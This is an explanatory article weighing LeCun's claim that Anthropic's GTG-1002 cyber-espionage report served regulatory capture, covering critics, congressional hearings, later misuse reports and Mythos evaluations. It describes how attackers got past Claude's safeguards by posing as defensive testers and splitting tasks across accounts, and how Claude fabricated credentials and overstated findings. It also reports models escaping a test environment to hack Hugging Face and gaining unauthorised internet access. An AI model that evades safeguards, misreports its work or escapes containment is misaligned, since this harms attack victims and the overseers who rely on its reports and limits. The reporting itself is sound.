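# Yann LeCun's charge that AI cyberattack warnings serve regulatory capture

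## What LeCun told Senator Murphy, and the report they were arguing about

In November 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun accused AI companies of using warnings about cyberattacks to obtain regulation that would wipe out their competitors. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had announced that it had caught hackers using Claude to attack companies and government agencies, and it blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, took this as a reason to regulate AI at once. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly told Murphy that he was being fooled.

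Anthropic made its announcement on Thursday 13 November, and Murphy posted on social media the same day. "Guys wake the f up," he wrote, according to Common Dreams. "This is going to destroy us—sooner than we think," he added, "if we don't make AI regulation a national priority tomorrow."

LeCun's reply to Murphy appears to date from 14 November. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025) quotes it in full: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture ..."

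LeCun named no company. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* took him to mean companies like Anthropic, which is the natural reading because Murphy was reacting to Anthropic's espionage report. But LeCun wrote "studies", in the plural, and he had made the complaint before that report existed. In 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of the same thing, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*. A month before the exchange with Murphy, the White House AI adviser David Sacks also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

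### The terms of the dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is bent to serve the firms it governs. In the textbook case, a company that cannot get rid of a law wins over the officials who enforce it. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines. In 40 years, the board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major airline.

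In LeCun's version, a firm asks for strict rules that it can meet and its rivals cannot, so it can shut them out without compliant officials. Fortune (2026) explains Sacks's form of the accusation, in which Anthropic uses fear of AI's risks to persuade the government to adopt strict regulations that only Anthropic can easily comply with, eliminating competition from startups and open-source models.

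The models LeCun calls open source are more precisely called open-weight models. Training an AI model sets the values of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. If the developer publishes these numbers, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's own service, so the developer can watch for misuse (people deliberately using the model to do harm, as distinct from harm the model does unprompted) and can cut a user off. Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic was able to notice the hackers and ban their accounts.

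LeCun did not explain why a warning about the misuse of a closed model would threaten open ones. His reasoning was probably that a frightened legislature would require developers to monitor their models and shut out attackers. Anthropic already does this, but the developer of an open-weight model could not do it for copies outside its control.

### Who was arguing

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He had a stake in the dispute because his employer, Meta, published open-weight models and he advocated for them. On 12 November, the day before Anthropic's announcement, *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that LeCun was leaving Meta after 12 years to start his own company. LeCun confirmed this a week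 later. Loyalty to Meta therefore explains less of his reply than it might seem to, although the founder of a new AI company has his own interest in how governments regulate AI.

Murphy already wanted AI regulated before Anthropic published its report. In June 2025 he published an essay calling it a "fraud" to argue that regulation would cost the United States its race with China, a fraud he said companies kept up for profit, as Axios (2025) reported. He also distrusted the industry's talk of safety. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quotes the same essay: "Any talk about ethical or moral AI is just whitewash." Even if someone played Murphy in November, he already supported regulation, though the report may have made him more urgent about it. He has kept to the position since, and in September 2026 the Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen listed him among the Democrats calling for new AI rules.

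Anthropic openly favours regulation. By October 2025 it had proposed a transparency framework as a possible model for federal law, and its co-founder Jack Clark was arguing for simple rules with thresholds to protect startups, according to The Decoder. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, reacted to the espionage report by complaining that the industry was pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules, but he made an exception for Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered what he called "inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances", in a statement that Fortune (2025) read as aimed at Sacks. Anthropic has since drafted legislation, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) covers the reaction to a leaked draft. LeCun was therefore right that the people behind the report wanted regulation, but which rules they wanted,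 and why, is still disputed.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic published a blog post and a 13-page report, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Its investigators noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it. During that time they banned accounts as they found them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They labelled the group behind the activity GTG-1002. In the blog post, Anthropic stated "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

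GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Its argument depends less on the success rate, which was low, than on how the group worked. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that acts as an agent, meaning it works through long tasks in a loop and operates other software with only occasional human direction. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". On X it wrote that the attack "has significant implications for cybersecurity in the age of AI agents". Fortune (2025) quoted that line the next day.

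Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets and built the framework that gave Claude its tasks. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, several organisations at a time, and in the third phase looked for weaknesses and tested whether they were real. In the fourth it gathered login credentials and used them to reach further into a network. In the fifth it extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. The sixth phase covers the records Claude kept of the whole operation, which let the operators resume after a break. Anthropic saw signs that the operators also passed their access on to other teams. Despite Claude's training against harmful requests, the operators got it to cooperate by posing as security professionals doing legitimate defensive testing.

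Humans kept the main decisions. The report lists three points at which they had to approve the next step: before Claude moved from reconnaissance to an actual break-in, before it used stolen credentials to go deeper, and before data left the victim's network. The blog post gives "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, which is compatible with the report if some approvals recurred. In one of two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, which concerned a database, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The human therefore accounted for at most a seventh of the total time in each example.

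The most widely repeated figure was 80 to 90 percent. The report gives this as Claude's share of the "tactical" work, which Anthropic estimated from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. The blog post changed it to 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign", a larger claim than the company's data could support. A campaign also includes choosing whom to attack, building the framework, and any work the operators did without Claude, which Anthropic could not see. The report is also somewhat imprecise, since it puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort".

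The blog post also contained an error. It originally gave Claude's rate as thousands of requests per second. On 14 November Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is slower by a factor of hundreds or more. The corrected rate is still too fast for a human typist, so it still supports the argument that a machine was doing the work. Murphy posted on 13 November, before the correction.

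Anthropic itself reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data." For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything Claude claimed to have obtained, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic and outside experts made much the same point in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

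Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, but it still drew broader conclusions. It wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced AI models, and that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now be able to mount attacks of this size. Both claims may be right, but the case is weak evidence for them because it involved one company's model, used by a group that Anthropic itself described as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

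The company asked security teams to try AI for defence, and it asked the industry to share information about threats, improve detection and put stronger safeguards on AI platforms. It said it keeps releasing models that people can misuse in this way because the same abilities make Claude valuable to defenders. Insurance Journal noted that some readers saw the disclosure as marketing. Neither document contains a call for legislation or any mention of open-weight models, and the words "open source" appear only in connection with the ordinary security-testing tools that the attackers used. Murphy added the demand for regulation himself. The text of the report therefore cannot prove LeCun's charge, though the charge could still be true, since a company can publish an alarming report and later use it to lobby.

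### Three claims in two sentences

LeCun's reply runs together three claims which could be true or false separately.

One of LeCun's claims was that the evidence was dubious, but he did not tell Murphy what was wrong with it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* recounts that he reposted a criticism by another X user, Arnaud Bertrand, who had asked Claude whether the report contained any evidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state and been told it contained none. That criticism concerns only who carried out the attack. Security researchers, some of whom The Stack quoted alongside LeCun, raised more detailed objections about whether the attack happened and how much of it Claude performed.

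Another claim is that someone was using the evidence to frighten lawmakers. This could be true even if the report were entirely accurate, because facts can also be used to scare people into acting hastily. Whether it is true depends on what members of Congress did after reading the report and what Anthropic asked them for. Some weeks later, two senators besides Murphy, Democrat Maggie Hassan and Republican Joni Ernst, wrote to the national cyber director asking for a "robust response" to such attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

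LeCun's most serious claim is that all this was done to have open models "regulated out of existence". The words "so that" make this a claim about a company's intentions, which outsiders can seldom observe. They can, however, read the rules the company has supported and see whether a developer who publishes model weights could comply with them. A rule could also cripple open-weight models unintentionally, in which case LeCun's worry would be justified even though he was wrong about Anthropic's motives. He offered Murphy no argument for this claim or for the other two.

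## Whether the espionage report was a "dubious study"

LeCun had not explained why he called the study dubious, but within days professional hacking investigators gave reasons to doubt it. Most accepted that hackers were misusing AI, but they objected that Anthropic had shown too little evidence and overstated its conclusions.

### Evidence that outsiders could check

A company that uncovers a hacking campaign usually publishes indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that help defenders recognise an attack. Anthropic published none. The next day, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." An offensive-security specialist called djnn listed what such a report normally contains, including domain names linked to the attack, the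 attackers' tools and the origins of their phishing emails. djnn found none of this in the paper and wrote that it "smells like bullshit", according to The Stack. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said the report highlighted a growing concern but "doesn't supply verifiable threat intelligence evidence".

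The Stack compared Anthropic with Volexity, a security firm that reported in October 2025 on another group of hackers using language models and published indicators. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from clues such as the hackers' "nonsensical decisions" and the pace of their campaigns. Anthropic could directly see how the hackers in its own case used Claude, so it probably had better evidence than Volexity, but it published less of that evidence.

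Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given its indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, repeated this under oath at a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025. In his written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he added that the recipients included other leading AI labs. Those organisations could check at least part of Anthropic's account, so announcing an invented attack would have been risky, but Murphy and the public had only the company's word. Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on later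 attacks by other groups, includes indicators for several of them.

Indicators can confirm that an attack took place but are much less useful for working out how much of it a model carried out. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, because without them nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. Graham's written testimony contained none of these.

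Some of the suspicion came from an earlier Anthropic claim. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, said that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". According to The Stack, the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have made up both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that another security researcher, Daniel Card, called the espionage report "a marketing stunt". Anthropic did have a commercial interest, since it was recommending AI as a defence against AI. That is a good reason to ask for proof, but it does not show that the report was false.

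### The attribution to China

LeCun reposted an accurate complaint that the report lacked evidence of Chinese state backing. Anthropic gave no grounds for its attribution, and the Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement.

Klein later told CyberScoop why the hackers had been linked to the Chinese state. He said that their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, that their targets suited the Chinese Ministry of State Security, and that they worked roughly nine to six and took weekends off. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security much the same, adding that the hackers kept Chinese lunch breaks and national holidays. He also cited technical evidence from the network they used to disguise their access to Claude.

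The working hours are weak evidence, because they would fit almost any office worker in that time zone, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The holidays point to China but not to its government. Overlapping infrastructure can identify a particular group, but Anthropic described the overlap only in general terms.

Some critics found the story itself odd. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why China's hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected a state group to build its own tool, since Anthropic was likely to catch a group using Claude. "So they did want to be seen," she told CyberScoop. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the best available. He credited this to limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supports, so the explanation suited the company. It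 still fits the facts better than Saade's, because hackers who wanted publicity would hardly have worked so hard to hide. According to Graham, they routed the attack through a hidden network and spread it over many accounts, so that each handled only a harmless-looking piece.

### Ordinary tools and few break-ins

Beaumont also objected that the techniques in the report were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic agrees about the techniques. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new ones and that the hackers had applied existing methods at scale. A commentary in Lawfare called the use of common tools "exactly what we'd expect". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial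 and not scary" but said he was worried that the AI had largely run the sequence of steps itself.

The suggestion that ordinary automation would have done as well is harder to answer. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Her point concerns marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. Anthropic published no comparison that would settle the question. The closest is Graham's "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, but he did not say whether that team would also have used scripts.

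Most of the attempted break-ins failed, as Graham acknowledged. The failures limit the damage the campaign can have done, but they are a poor measure of what AI contributed, because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same thirty or so targets. Anthropic also detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and cut it short. Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, said the small number of successes was one of the details that "ring true", although he thought other parts of the story were probably overstated.

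### What 80 to 90 percent measured

Claude's 80 to 90 percent share drew the most doubt. Mitrokotsa did not believe the figure, because linking the stages of an attack without human checks is still difficult. Anthropic never showed how it calculated the percentage from its data, and it kept changing what the percentage measured. The full report and the blog post had already differed when Graham described it in written testimony as a share of the campaign's tasks. When he spoke to the committee, he described it as a share of the work "that previously required humans to do".

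Anthropic's report gives time ranges for two worked examples. For the break-in, the shortest times are an hour for Claude and two minutes for the operator, which makes the human share 2 minutes out of 62, or about 3 percent. The longest times make it 10 minutes out of 250, or 4 percent. The same calculation for the database extraction gives 4 and 5 percent. Measured by time, Claude therefore did a larger share of the work than Anthropic claimed.

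Counting tasks gives another answer for Claude's share of the work, but that answer depends on how finely the work is divided. Anthropic lists fourteen steps for Claude in the break-in and two for the operator, who reviews the findings and approves the attack, so Claude's share is 88 percent. But Anthropic also groups Claude's fourteen steps into five larger tasks, which makes its share five out of seven, or 71 percent.

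Each example also contains one decision to proceed, and a human made it both times.

| Claude's share of | Breaking in | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 96–97% | 95–96% |
| Listed steps | 88% (14 of 16) | 82% (9 of 11) |
| Decisions to proceed | None (0 of 1) | None (0 of 1) |

The share of time matters for scale because an operator who is needed for 2 minutes in every 62, or 10 in every 250, could in principle run 25 to 31 such attacks at once, close to the number of organisations GTG-1002 targeted. That assumes the checks never overrun or collide, and that the examples are typical, which Anthropic did not establish. The share of tasks is a rough guide to how much labour the hackers saved. Neither figure shows who was in control, and Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention" was misleading on that point. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was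 "not fully automatic". Both figures also leave out the work of building the attack framework, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part.

Even after Graham's testimony, outsiders could not verify the attribution, reproduce the 80 to 90 percent figure or compare Claude with ordinary automation, so "dubious" was a fair word for the report as public evidence. Its conclusion could still be true, however, and by the end of 2026 there was much more evidence about whether AI makes serious cyberattacks easier.

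### Attacks observed since

Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne had anticipated this. He wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even if current AI-enabled hacking was "lame", defenders would be foolish to assume it would stay that way. At the December hearing, Google security executive Royal Hansen testified that attackers were already using malware that calls on language models to write malicious code or to disguise itself, though he described this as "still nascent". A month earlier, according to the BBC, Google's researchers had found that such tools were not very successful and were still being tested.

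In its September 2026 report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic concluded that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search for unknown flaws in network equipment around the clock, which turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

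Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, and it is still reporting on its own product. But outsiders have more evidence to check its account against this time. Anthropic attributed one espionage campaign to an actor that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group, and Microsoft had already described the same method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report is evidence that the attacks happened, but not necessarily that AI did what Anthropic says it did.

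The company also described AI's autonomy more cautiously than it had in 2025. It wrote that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, that the attacks were of familiar kinds, and that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. On this account, AI mainly makes attacks cheaper and faster to run. A separate Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is consistent with this. It found that the most dangerous users stood out for how they organised the model's work and no longer for their technical skill.

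Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, investigated a similar case in which a Chinese-speaking hacker had set up the Chinese model DeepSeek to run attacks. The model looked for targets and their weaknesses, found attack tools and launched attacks without human intervention. But the confirmed damage came from break-ins the hacker carried out by hand. The case supports both Anthropic's claim that the problem extends beyond Claude and the sceptics' view that AI still needs a capable human to get results.

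### What newer models can do in tests

In all these cases the hackers used models weaker than the best available. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models, its strongest at this work, so most of what is known about them comes from tests and defenders' use. Schneier writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged the model too dangerous to release publicly and gave access to about 50 organisations.

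On 9 April, LeCun wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" in a post that NewsX reproduced. He was replying to AISLE, a startup which claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. His accusation had changed since November, when he told Murphy that the warnings were a means of getting rid of competitors. Self-delusion implies that the people giving the warnings believe them.

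The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. AISI also tested whether Mythos could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later found that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

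The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos had a clearer advantage in exploiting software flaws than in finding them, which explains why people disagreed so sharply. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it by writing code that turns it into a way in. On a combined index made up mostly of exploitation tests, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262 percent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false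 alarms.

LeCun was therefore partly right about Mythos. AISLE's evidence and the curl result both suggest that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. But neither shows how well those models could exploit them, and the tests show a large advance in exploitation. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just "hype". Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, which is modestly better.

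None of this proves that Mythos could break into a well-defended organisation. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the testers did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and had already given it access to the network. But real networks are often badly defended too. Daniel Card made this point when he criticised the espionage report, complaining that many organisations cannot get their staff to choose decent passwords and that attackers "still wreck them with bash scripts", meaning simple automated commands. He took it as a reason to worry less about AI. But if many networks are that easy to break into, a model that can beat only weak defences has plenty of targets, and one person can use it to attack dozens of them at once.

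## What Congress did with the report, and what Anthropic asked for

LeCun told Murphy that he was "being played". Readers can check what lawmakers concluded from the espionage report, and what Anthropic wanted from them, in the letters, testimony and bills that followed.

On 26 November 2025, thirteen days after Anthropic published the report, three Republican chairmen from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei asking him to testify. They were Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the full committee, and the subcommittee chairmen Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen. They called the findings alarming but repeated them accurately. They described Claude's 80 to 90 percent as a share of the "tactical workload", the narrower version of the figure, and noted that Claude had overstated its progress and made up credentials. But their only sources were Anthropic's report and a Wall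 Street Journal article, and they mentioned none of the objections security researchers had raised for almost two weeks.

Politicians described the attack less carefully elsewhere. The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described an attack "against the U.S. company", although the hackers had used Anthropic's product to attack others. On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) told the national cyber director that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". They left out the report's word "tactical" and did not mention Claude's errors.

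Neither letter called for rules on AI developers. The senators asked six questions, including when Anthropic had told the government, whether the hackers had targeted American agencies, and how Congress could help. Garbarino concluded that defenders needed AI too. "We cannot expect to counter autonomous, machine-speed cyber aggression" with human response times alone, he said in a statement to Axios for *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*.

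### Anthropic's requests

Amodei did not appear at the hearing on 17 December. Logan Graham testified for Anthropic instead, alongside Google's Royal Hansen, the head of a quantum-security company, and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. The record printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security contains Graham's spoken and written testimony and a later written answer to a member's question. Across the three, he made five requests:

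- Congress should give a permanent legal basis and more resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, in Anthropic's case under a voluntary agreement.
- AI companies and the government should have formal channels for sharing intelligence about attacks.
- Industry should make its models useful to defenders and get the models to them, while the government identifies the infrastructure that most needs protection.
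- The largest AI developers should disclose how they test for national security risks and reduce them, under what Graham called "light-touch guardrails".
- The United States should maintain and strengthen its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

Some of this would help Anthropic's business. The company sells AI to defenders, and Graham wrote that CAISI's testing allows Anthropic to "launch our commercial models more rapidly". But he did not ask for licences or any restriction on open-weight models. In his written testimony, "open-source" refers only to security software. Graham did not use the attack to argue against open models, though a hearing full of worried legislators was a good opportunity if Anthropic wanted to make that case.

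Two parts of the testimony still favour LeCun's reading. Graham argued that Anthropic could catch the hackers because they "had to use our systems". He meant this as an argument for chip controls, which he credited with keeping Chinese models behind American ones. It works equally well against open-weight models, whose developers cannot watch for misuse, and a legislator could easily use it that way. The claim that the hackers had to use Anthropic's systems was also too strong. Graham wrote that "many models available today could soon be able to conduct such an attack", and Unit 42 has since investigated a hacker who used DeepSeek.

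The chip controls are the other point in LeCun's favour. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek release many of the leading open-weight models and need advanced chips to train them. Slowing those labs also slows the supply of open models that compete with Claude. In his later answer, Graham called the controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have". But the controls also hold back Chinese developers of closed models, and they do not stop anyone from publishing or downloading weights. They could make open models scarcer or weaker, which is much less than regulating them out of existence.

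### What members made of the attack

Chips came up repeatedly because President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced ones to China. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked how anyone could defend the sale when China had just launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". In his written testimony, however, Graham described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not described a campaign aimed at the United States. Coates made a similar mistake in his written testimony, citing Anthropic's report for "multiple targets across the United States", though the report described targets in several countries.

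Graham did not correct Magaziner, though he did correct Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican who seemed to think the hackers had broken into Anthropic. Magaziner was moving quickly and Coates took his question, so Graham's silence may mean little. Still, the exchange is the best evidence in the hearing for LeCun's complaint, because a congressman was more alarmed than the facts justified and Anthropic, whose policy his alarm supported, did not correct him.

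Magaziner then asked what regulation was needed to guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI, and suggested that the country should set baseline standards. This was the day's most direct invitation to ask for regulation. Hansen answered by describing Google's own security framework, which is voluntary for companies. Magaziner then yielded, and Graham did not answer the question.

Ogles opened the hearing by saying, "This is not about slowing innovation," but near the end he gave its most dramatic warning, "If we don't get this right, we are screwed." He promised the witnesses that he would answer his phone at any hour. He also proposed an outside working group that would report back to Congress, and said he wanted to discuss it with each of them. Such a group could let AI companies shape the rules they would have to follow. That comes closer to textbook regulatory capture than anything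 Graham requested, though the idea was Ogles's.

Other members used the attack to support various causes. Luttrell concluded that Congress could not regulate AI because "it is too fast". Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a ten-year renewal of a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency. The members seem to have found a new argument for what they already wanted, rather than being steered by Anthropic towards one policy.

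Coates made the proposal with the clearest consequences for open-weight models. He wanted software contracts to disclose which AI models a product uses and where those models come from. He singled out DeepSeek, citing research by the security firm CrowdStrike that found the model writes less secure code when a request mentions subjects such as Tibet. Buyers could still choose DeepSeek under such a rule, but some probably would not. LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that nobody proposed concrete legislation at the hearing.

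### Bills, and an order against state laws

No bill or federal rule appears to have cited the espionage report. The committee's press release promoted two of Ogles's cybersecurity bills, which the House passed in November, but both were already before Congress by September. In January 2026, CAISI asked for comments in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which was not a rule.

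In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the closest match to Graham's list, a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would write CAISI into law and, according to FedScoop, authorise $100 million a year for it for three years. Cybersecurity Dive reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks, and that independent auditors would check that they complied. Graham had asked for the first two of these measures but not for the audits. In July the pair introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

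This effort began before Anthropic's report, though the report may have helped it along. MeriTalk reported that Obernolte's plan for CAISI builds on the work of an AI task force in the previous Congress. It also reported that a Senate bill to give CAISI a legal basis revived one that a committee had approved in 2024.

In December 2025, about a month after Anthropic's report, Trump issued an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI by threatening to withhold federal funds. When LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about it at the hearing, Coates warned against a "patchwork" of state regulations. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would also override state AI regulation for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

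In 2026 Murphy and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order. In the announcement, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, Murphy mentioned lost jobs, chatbots that could addict children, higher utility bills and loneliness, but not cyberattacks. He was already backing a ban on AI chatbots for children two weeks before Anthropic's report, according to WSHU's *Blumenthal, Murphy introduce bipartisan bill to ban AI chatbots for kids* (2025). The espionage report prompted an angry post from him, but there is little sign that it changed what he was working on.

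A much tougher proposal followed a different kind of incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source developers. Nobody had misused the models to attack the company. Days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a page on Lieu's website. This could be a serious problem for open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall them. But in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu gives hacking by "advanced closed-weight models" as the reason for urgency.

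Lawmakers also used such incidents to criticise Anthropic. In April 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, brought up the Chinese hackers while pressing Amodei to explain why the company had weakened some of its safety rules, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the internet on three occasions. House members responded with a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, demanding federal guardrails and an investigation into Anthropic's "culpability". If Anthropic publishes such reports to get its competitors regulated, it is taking a considerable risk with its own business.

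### Mythos and the White House

Claude Mythos Preview had a much greater effect on the government than the espionage report. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on AI cyber threats on 7 and 8 May 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On 13 May Graham led a closed briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee, with a live demonstration of the model. An attendee told CyberScoop, for *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, that members of both parties concentrated on preserving America's lead in computing power and also wanted to know whether federal agencies were using Mythos. A committee aide said the demonstration showed how urgently those agencies needed access to the best American models. That reaction is commercially useful to Anthropic, but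 it is not a demand for regulation.

On the same day, 35 House members from both parties sent the national cyber director a letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They cited Anthropic's statements that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws and that more than 99 percent of them remained unpatched. They asked for a plan to handle the coming surge in flaw reports, a voluntary program to give trusted defenders early access to new models, and a way to detect sudden jumps in what AI can do. The emergencies they listed to plan for included open-weight models with hacking abilities similar to Mythos's, stolen model weights, and an American model released without effective safeguards. They did not ask the government to restrict open-weight models.

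The Trump administration changed its tone the most. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance, much like LeCun, suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. By May 2026 officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials still disagreed about how aggressive any new rules should be, which had delayed action.

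Anthropic is unlikely to have fooled the administration into this change. The government was fighting the company in court at the time. It had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models. Officials also didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, because the National Security Agency was already using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

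## Whether misuse warnings lead to rules that shut out open models

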